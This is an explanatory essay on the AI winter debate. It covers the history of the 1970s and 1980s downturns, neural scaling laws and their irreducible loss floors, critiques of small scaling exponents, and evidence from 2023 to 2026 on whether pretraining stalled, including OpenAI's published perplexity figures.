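# The AI winter debate: has neural-network scaling stalled, and is a new paradigm needed?

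## What an AI winter is and what neural-network scaling means

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it collapse. Most histories count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. People have repeatedly forecast a third during the boom that started around 2012. That boom rests on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Much of their improvement has come from scaling, which means building larger networks and training them on more data with more computing power. Critics say scaling is reaching its limits. Even if they are right, a stall, meaning an end or near end to technical improvement, would not necessarily bring a winter, because funding and interest could continue.

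### Networks, parameters, tokens and training

A neural network small enough to work through by hand has all the main parts of a large one. Suppose a language has only three words, *rain*, *falls* and *stops*, and the network must guess the next word from the last one. It gives each of the three words a score. Each score is an adjustable number that links one input word to one output word, so the network has nine of these numbers, called parameters or weights. The units of text that go in and come out are called tokens. Here each token is a whole word, but in a real language model a token can also be a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.

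All nine parameters start at zero. After *rain*, the three candidates have equal scores, and a standard formula (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities of one third each. If the training text contains the pair "rain falls", the simplest training method raises the weight from *rain* to *falls* by two thirds, the gap between one third and certainty, and lowers the weights from *rain* to the two wrong candidates by one third each. The same formula then gives *falls* a probability of about 58%. The usual measure of error is the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the network gave to the correct token, and here it drops from 1.10 to 0.55. Its average over a long text is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Training consists of a very large number of such corrections, which store regularities such as "rain falls"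 in the weights without anyone writing them down as rules.

Frank Rosenblatt built a similar machine, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US military. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. Training strengthened or weakened the weights until the outputs fitted the sample images. Modern networks have many layers between input and output. Large language models have billions of parameters and take account of thousands of earlier tokens instead of one. Haigh explains in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in the same journal, that GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer is a network design that Google researchers proposed in 2017 and that suits training on many processors at once.

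Developers usually make such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code, as the toy network did with its three words. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests, suit this stage because attempts are easy to score.

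After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. It can answer immediately, write out a long series of intermediate steps first, or make several attempts and select among them. The last two options use more inference-time compute, which is the arithmetic done while a model answers. A developer can therefore increase compute in pretraining, in reinforcement learning or at inference, and much of the disagreement over whether scaling has stalled arises because people mean different kinds of scaling.

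### The warning of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" became well known through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American conference. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel with a worst case that he thought unlikely, according to the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In his scenario, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse within five years because its autonomous vehicles did not work. Japan's rival Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

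Two other panellists, Roger Schank and John McDermott, did not propose on the panel the chain of events that popular histories credit to them, in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. It is still a reasonable sketch of how a winter could feed on itself. Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. Companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He feared that the groups would disappoint and that the companies' presidents would complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, who could turn off the research money. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon didn't blame the press either, and he doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts at all. He went through the mistaken expectations a customer might have about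 what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded and how well a finished system performed. In each case he expected the customer to end up better informed and still willing to pay.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also expected government money to continue through a commercial shake-out. Both were wrong. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by the end of the decade the collapse was happening much as Drew McDermott had described.

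### Two winters, and what each one cut

The trouble of the 1970s had several causes, and the one involving neural networks was a mathematical result. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a study of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a network cannot compute "exclusive or", a function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network's output switches on when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the sum is zero and the output must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative. With either input on alone, the output must switch on, so each weight must exceed *t*. But then the two weights together exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the output wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. No set of weights works, so training cannot solve the problem.

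Adding another layer removes the limit, but nobody at the time had a practical way to train such a network. Gary Marcus, a scientist, entrepreneur and prominent critic of scaling, writes in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for more than a decade and that Rosenblatt lost some of his research funding. Even Marcus judges the book's doubts about more complex networks "unduly pessimistic".

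In Britain, the usual account blames a collapse in support for AI on a survey that the Science Research Council commissioned from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill presented the survey as a lay person's view, formed over two months of reading and talking with researchers. He approved of industrial automation and of computer work that helped explain the brain, but opposed funding attempts to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh writes that the Council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) printed the survey with replies from Michie and others.

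In the United States, Congress barred DARPA in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose. Until then, a few laboratories, mainly at MIT and Stanford, had received large sums without formal competition or promised results.

The 1970s downturn may not have been an AI winter. Haigh found that membership of the main American special-interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, years usually described as the worst of the first winter. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, keeps the conventional dating of that winter, from the mid-1970s to 1980. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a few famous laboratories could have lost easily obtained funding while the field around them grew. But if a winter requires both funding and interest to collapse, the 1970s are a weak example, and anyone who argues from "two previous winters" has only one good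 case.

The fall of expert systems is a good example of an AI winter. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if-then rules. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into manufacturing configurations. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1985, businesses were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems, according to Senator. Some of that money went to Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

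Expert systems gave unreliable results on cases near or beyond the edge of what their rules' writers had foreseen, and they could not learn. They were also expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which Haigh takes as a sign of why few other companies could follow. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash to hardware, since products that needed special machines could not compete once cheap desktop computers spread. DEC's staffing makes maintenance the more convincing cause for the software, while the hardware explanation fits the makers of Lisp machines. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical supercomputing. Start-ups could no longer raise funds, research grants became harder to win, and attendance at AI conferences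 fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999.

Neural-network research continued through both periods, mostly under other names and in other departments. By the 1980s the standard AI textbooks left it out or dismissed it in a sentence or two, but engineers kept working on pattern recognition, and psychologists used networks as models of the mind. In 1986, the year AI conference attendance peaked, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how to train networks with several layers by back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate a correction for each weight. Bell Labs applied the method to handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used its networks. Haigh notes that neural networks nonetheless stayed marginal until the 2010s. Their breakthrough came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky,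 Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won a leading image-recognition contest.

A winter is poor evidence that an idea has failed. People who favour rules and logic over neural networks can take some comfort from this, since their methods survived the 1990s as "business logic" and as features of database software.

### The scaling hypothesis and the "wall"

Back-propagation was already 26 years old when AlexNet won. The main change was a larger supply of training images and of graphics processors, which are cheap chips that do many calculations in parallel, though better network designs also helped. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of language models fell in a regular way as the networks, their training data and the computation used to train them grew.

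That regularity has been observed over a measured range. The scaling hypothesis extends it to the claim that larger networks of broadly the same kind, trained with more data and compute, will keep becoming more capable without any new basic idea. The weak form of the hypothesis predicts useful gains from the next few increases in scale. The strong form, which Senator lists as one of three schools of thought about AI's future, is that scaling will lead all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full breadth of human abilities. Evidence for the weak form is only slight evidence for the strong form.

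Marcus's March 2022 essay attacked the strong form, though its title went further than its text. He argued that OpenAI's measurements tracked word prediction, which is not the same as comprehension, and that the so-called laws were trends that could end, as the long improvement in computer chips had arguably begun to slow. He also cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, improved less on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures. He concluded that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

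Scaling has diminishing returns when each added unit of compute helps less than the one before, and it hits a wall when more compute doesn't help at all. The evidence Marcus cited could at most support diminishing returns, and only for the models and tests of that time. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as an explanation of why scaling would not reach AGI, a claim that large further gains would not refute. He also wasn't forecasting a winter. He wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years, because researchers were growing more open to hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, which work by explicit rules and logic.

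### Four claims that need separate tests

Forecasts of a new winter tend to combine claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

Progress has stalled if the best systems can do little or nothing this year that they could not do last year. Falling returns on each unit of compute do not prove a stall, because developers can increase spending faster than the returns shrink.

Neural networks could lack something fundamental in their design and still improve rapidly for years. Finding a limitation also doesn't show how it will be overcome. Minsky and Papert were right about the limits of networks with one layer of weights, but the solution was still a neural network, with more layers and a way to train them.

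The argument that other designs would be more reliable needs a comparison on the same tasks. Marcus cited a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of three to one. But expert systems broke down on cases their developers had not foreseen, even though anyone could read their rules.

Investors and governments decide whether the funding stops. They can withdraw it while the technology is improving, or continue it through a stall if existing products make money. Far more is at stake than in the 1980s, with corporate investment in AI passing $252 billion in 2024, according to a Stanford AI Index figure quoted by Senator. He sees three ways such a boom could end. In disillusionment, investors and governments cut funding, as in a winter. In realism, the excitement fades slowly and the technology settles into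 use as one component among others. In explosion, which he does not rule out for language models, the technology meets or exceeds expectations.

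## How fast returns from scale diminish

A plateau is a third possibility, between diminishing returns and a wall. On a plateau, the error approaches a level above zero that it will never pass, so the remaining gains shrink towards nothing. All three look alike over a short stretch of a graph, but they imply different futures. Researchers measured diminishing returns in 2020 and described them as such, so supporters of scaling should have expected slow gains.

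### The power law of 2020

The measurements came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the log-perplexity, or loss, follows a power law:

L = A / N^α

Here L is the loss, N is the amount of a resource such as parameters or data, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−α, whatever the starting value of N. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the exponents in the table below, and the other figures are calculated from them. Each row assumes that no other resource is in short supply.

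| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% | 84% | about 9,100-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 94% | 80% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 97% | 89% | about a million-fold |

Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to pay for both a larger model and more training.

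Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their discussion that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale", and they expected the loss to level off before it reached zero. They based their case for larger models on the regularity of the trends, which held over more than six orders of magnitude, so a developer could forecast the loss of an expensive training run from cheap ones.

### A floor under the loss

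A pure power law can't hold for ever, because it would eventually take the loss to almost nothing, and no predictor can achieve that on real text. In the three-word language used earlier to explain training, suppose that *falls* follows *rain* half the time and *stops* follows it the other half, at random. The best possible prediction gives each word a probability of 50%, with a loss of the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. This loss is called irreducible because nothing in the text indicates which word comes next, so a network of any size can't do better.

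At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built such a floor into their formula. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss, which they identify with the entropy (the inherent unpredictability) of natural text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponents are roughly three to four and a half times the ones from 2020, but they apply only to the loss above the floor. The total still falls slowly.

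The new formula also changed how developers divided their training compute, which comes to about 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in about equal proportion, because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows. DeepMind tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

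Nobody has measured E directly. It is extrapolated from a curve fitted to models that were small by later standards. Kaplan and colleagues had reached a similar figure from the point where two of their fitted trends would contradict each other, near a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though they called these numbers highly uncertain. The match with E's value of 1.69 may be a coincidence, since the two teams used different text and the value depends on how text is split into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that the distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and using that distance has become common practice. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, estimates the floor first and then studies only the loss above it.

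### The 1,024-fold argument

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) make a quantitative case against further scaling in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They assume that loss follows a pure power law with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.10. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. They compare this with the numerical methods physicists use to solve equations. Most grid methods have an exponent of about 2, so halving the error takes 1.4 times as many grid points. Random-sampling methods have an exponent of about 1/2 and need four times as many samples, which specialists already regard as poor. Succi and colleagues call the language-model regime unsustainable in its use of energy.

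They do not say that scaling has hit a wall. To them, a wall would be a negative exponent, where more data makes the model worse. They accept that the exponents have stayed positive over many orders of magnitude.

Most of the loss may be irreducible, in which case a small exponent for the total hides a larger one for the part that can fall. Succi and colleagues attribute this objection to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). They answer it with a "running" exponent, the slope that a pure power law would need to match the curve at a given point. When the loss has a floor, the running exponent equals the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, so it falls towards zero as that share shrinks. They take 1/3 as the true exponent, close to Hoffmann's 0.34. If the floor is 10% of the loss at N = 1, it exceeds the reducible part once N passes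 729. If it is 1%, this happens just below a million. Real models are far larger than both, so Succi and colleagues conclude that the small exponents are the relevant ones and that the floor "does not remove the unsustainability issue".

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support the 1,024-fold figure. Suppose the loss is 1.00, of which 0.70 is an irreducible floor and 0.30 is reducible, and the reducible part falls with an exponent of 1/3. The apparent exponent is initially 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.1, the value used in the argument. With further scaling, however, the loss falls quite differently than it would with a constant exponent of 0.1.

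| Resources | Reducible loss | Total loss | Apparent exponent | Total loss if the exponent stayed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 8× | 0.150 | 0.850 | 0.059 | 0.812 |
| 64× | 0.075 | 0.775 | 0.032 | 0.660 |
| 1,024× | 0.030 | 0.730 | 0.014 | 0.500 |

No increase in resources can halve the total loss, because 0.50 lies below the floor, so even a 1,024-fold increase would not be enough. The 1,024-fold figure is also far too high for the reducible part of the loss, which halves with 8 times the resources. A 1,024-fold increase would remove 90% of it.

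Succi and colleagues have one more reason for insisting on the total loss. A sound numerical method must be consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as resources grow without limit, and they think a loss that never reaches zero fails this test. But if text contains real randomness, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E. The counterpart of numerical error is therefore the loss above E, which does vanish in Hoffmann's formula.

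Scaling still requires large increases in compute. An exponent of 1/3 means slower improvement than the 1/2 of random sampling. Halving the whole reducible loss takes eight times the parameters and eight times the data, which is 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute. With Hoffmann's unequal exponents, the factor is about 90. The next halving takes the same factor again and removes half as much loss. Whether anyone can sustain that depends on the price of compute and on how much the remaining loss affects what models can do, neither of which can be determined from the exponent.

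### Why the exponent is small

The pure power law fits image classifiers with exponents of around 0.5, compared with 0.076 for language models. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argued in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the difference comes from the data. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of these that matter for a prediction is the intrinsic dimension of the data, d.

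Their simple geometric derivation starts with a network that approximates a smooth function of d variables by dividing the input space into small cubes of side s and fitting a linear function inside each.

1. Filling the space takes N = 1/s^d cubes, and each needs its own parameters, so N stands for the size of the network.
2. Inside a cube, a straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
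3. The loss behaves like the square of that miss, so it is proportional to s⁴.
4. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

The exponent is therefore about 4/d. Doubling the fineness of the grid takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 input variables, and the measured exponents followed 4/d closely. The formula also fit simple image classifiers. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues later traced the exponents to d in a more general theory.

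The theory fitted language less well. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan estimated more than 90 inside a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Their theory allows for this gap because 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent. The derivation assumes a function with no special structure, and a network can do better when structure exists. When they built a nine-variable target by adding three separate three-variable functions, networks learned it at the rate for three dimensions.

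Succi and colleagues use the formula to conclude that any data with an intrinsic dimension above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1 and is "doomed to unsustainability". They add that rough, irregular data, such as measurements of turbulent flow, would have even smaller exponents. But the formula gives only a lower bound, so it cannot show that an exponent is small. At d = 40, it guarantees an exponent of at least about 0.1, and the actual exponent could be higher. GPT-2's measured dimension of 90 gives a bound of 0.044, well below the fitted exponent. The formula also describes how fast the loss approaches the entropy of the data, so it applies to the reducible part of the loss, where Hoffmann's exponent is 0.34.

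High dimension slows the gains from scaling, but it also lets them continue to larger networks. Sharma and Kaplan predicted that the size of the largest network still on the power law grows exponentially with the dimension d, and their teacher experiments matched this prediction.

Liu, Liu and Gore offer a different explanation. A network stores more features than it has room for, so they overlap and interfere, and widening the network reduces the interference. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, loss in their simplified model falls in inverse proportion to width, and openly released language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count grows as the cube of width, so the exponent for parameters is about 0.30, close to Hoffmann's 0.34. The review cautions that the match doesn't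 identify the mechanism throughout the network, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Without an agreed theory, nobody can predict from first principles where the trend will end, or whether a different design would have a larger exponent.

### From lower loss to better answers

Users care about a model's answers rather than its loss, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would produce better answers. They warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do.

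A small difference in total loss can accompany a clear difference in benchmark scores, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3%. Measured from the formula's floor of 1.69, the drop is about 19%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

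A larger study at Apple followed the whole curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Measures of loss tracked accuracy closely, with a statistical fit (R²) above 0.95. Accuracy also followed a power law of its own in training compute:

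−log Q = A / C^α

Suppose −ln Q falls as a power of compute, where Q is the share of correct answers after a correction for lucky guesses. Q then follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. If a model starts at 5% and its developer repeatedly increases compute by the factor that halves −ln Q, the score rises to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91%. The gain per step grows from 17 points to 25 and then shrinks to 8, although each step multiplies compute by the same factor.

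A flattening score is weak evidence about scaling, because scores on every percentage test flatten near the top. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute, using an assumed S-shaped curve anchored to two models. The fitted curve levels off near 95%, and beyond a certain scale each tenfold increase in compute adds less than one point. An S-shaped curve levels off by construction, so the graph shows at most that scores on one test are nearing their maximum, though Shukla treats the result as a mathematical proof of a limit to scaling.

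The link between loss and scores also has limits. When the Apple team trained on C4, a collection of general web text, the models kept improving on general questions but scored at chance on code and mathematics, so lower loss on one kind of text did not bring ability in another. Average loss can hide uneven progress even within a single language. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring the starting gap between kinds of text, such as regional varieties of English, and the rate at which scale closes or widens it. Predicting accuracy by first predicting loss gave average errors of more than 6%, compared with 2% for predicting accuracy directly, because errors in the two steps compounded. The Apple results cover only pretraining, and later stages of training can change a model's scores without following these curves.

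### Walls that hold for one task, resource or budget

The clearest example of a local wall comes from Delphi, an openly released series of language models that differ mainly in scale. Their loss was highly predictable. According to *About Delphi*, a page by the company FriendliAI, the developers used runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the final loss of the largest run, which used 10^23 operations. They published the forecast in advance, and it came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

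Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, followed a very different pattern. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that Delphi models scored near zero until compute reached about 10^22 operations, more than 3,000 times that of the smallest model. A researcher who tested only those models would have seen almost no gain from scale. At 10^23 operations the score was 25.9%, and a standard extrapolation from models of up to 10^22 operations missed that figure by 12 points.

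To measure progress below the threshold, van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of its words blanked out. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with both scale and the amount of help. The small models had been improving throughout, but the ordinary test was too hard to show it. The researchers then fitted a single curve relating scores to both hints and scale, and used it to predict scores without hints. When a stronger model also nudged each choice of word, models with at most 10^20 operations were enough to forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points.

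Scaling sometimes stalls because only one resource is growing. In 2022 most large language models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, and developers were mainly adding parameters. Hoffmann's formula gives a model with unlimited parameters and 300 billion tokens a loss of 1.94, which is no better than Chinchilla's with 70 billion parameters and more data. Adding parameters alone was leading to a plateau in loss, and more data lowered that plateau. Gains also vary by task. Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU overall but scored lower in college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (39% against 43%).

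*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) generalizes from these cases that a wall is specific to a task, a combination of network design and training method, a resource and a range of budgets. Wang models a task as a collection of separate pieces, each responsible for a share of the error. In one example, a network has learned every piece except one, which leaves an error of 15%. If the network can represent that piece but hasn't learned it yet, more training will remove the error. If its design can't represent the piece, the 15% is a permanent floor for that design, though not for another one. The two cases can look the same on a graph for a long time.

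Wang lists experimental signs that can separate the possible causes of a slowdown. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the cause was a temporary bottleneck. If a different design does better on the same data, the old design probably lacked something the task needs. If several well-chosen designs converge on the same floor, the limit probably lies in the task or the data. The framework is a mathematical proposal that has not yet been tested experimentally. Wang reanalyzed published training records but could not show that the mechanism operates in real models.

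Even an error floor shared by every model design may not be final, since some uncertainty depends on the information the model is given. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, however large. He divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into two parts. More context can close one part, for example when a system looks up a relevant document before answering. The other part comes from ambiguity in the task itself, as when a request has several equally good answers.

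## Whether pretraining stalled between 2023 and 2026

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger models were no longer bringing the gains their makers expected. The Information wrote about a model that OpenAI internally called Orion, in a story summarised by the Obsolete Newsletter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship, but some employees who used or tested it found the improvement far smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion did better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding, and it looked likely to cost more to run.

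OpenAI's main rivals seemed to have the same trouble. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites a Bloomberg report that a coming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was running late. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to co-found the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His remark carried weight because few people had done more to promote the scaling hypothesis. But The Obsolete Newsletter noted that his company had far less money than its competitors and would benefit if scale mattered less.

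### What each side made of Orion

Critics of scaling took the reports as confirmation. Gary Marcus had argued in April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns, and The Obsolete Newsletter had predicted in June that the next generation would bring a smaller jump than GPT-4 had. Unlike many headlines, the newsletter concluded only that returns to larger pretraining runs were levelling off. It left open whether deep learning as a whole was in trouble, since OpenAI had just improved its results by letting a model reason for longer.

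SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, offered a rival account of the missing Claude model. It reported that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, found that it had improved as the scaling trend predicted, and kept it in-house, using it to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could move most of the large model's ability into the smaller one, it had little reason to sell the large one.

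Both accounts relied on unnamed insiders, and neither included a measurement. "Disappointing" also meant disappointing compared with GPT-4, which had set a very high standard for new generations of models.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a cool reception. The subtitle of *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that* (Lee, 2025) described the model as showing "the power and limits of pretrained models". Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, believed OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5, released that summer, with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times more pretraining compute than the one before it.

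*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, attributed the retreat to two temporary limits. One was the supply of chips. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 10^27 operations, which by You's estimate required at least 200,000 processors, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total, and it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. The other limit was economic, because researchers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. The article called the result a pause in the growth of pretraining and reported that Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume it.

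In 2025 nobody outside the companies could tell whether pretraining had paused or plateaued, because either would produce a run of models that were no larger and no better at predicting text. Telling the two apart required the companies' own loss figures.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plotted the log-perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. Each value comes from the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning, on the same set of code, which OpenAI kept out of the training data.

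Perplexity is the constant *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 80% in one place and 20% in another. The natural logarithms of one over those probabilities are 0.22 and 1.61. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.92, almost exactly GPT-4's score. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.5, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

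| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | 2.68 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is one divided by the perplexity. Pachocki prefers to think of a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts text better can store it in fewer bits. GPT-4 needs about 1.32 bits per token of OpenAI's code and GPT-6.2 about 1.10, so GPT-6.2 would store the same files in 17% less space.

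For most of the period, the critics were right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.009 from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years later, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training.

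GPT-4.5 is the exception, and it matters most for the argument that pretraining hit a wall. Its loss was 0.037 below GPT-4's, about half the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Employees could fairly call that a smaller step, but if pretraining had hit a wall, there would have been no gain. GPT-4.5's successors had a higher loss because OpenAI chose to return to cheaper pretrained models, which it improved by other means.

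### The break in early 2026

Pretraining loss fell much faster after GPT-5.2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 published models and let the data determine where they meet. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model.

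The factor of seven is approximate. METR's range for the speed-up runs from about four to ten, and the estimate depends on where the series begins. Much of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a line that started at GPT-4 would probably be flatter, and the contrast with 2026 even larger.

The irreducible loss for OpenAI's code, the floor below which no model can go, is also unknown. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki listed this among the measure's weaknesses and added that, as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. The estimated size of the 2026 advance depends heavily on the assumed floor. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have removed a quarter of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.3, and almost half if it were 0.6.

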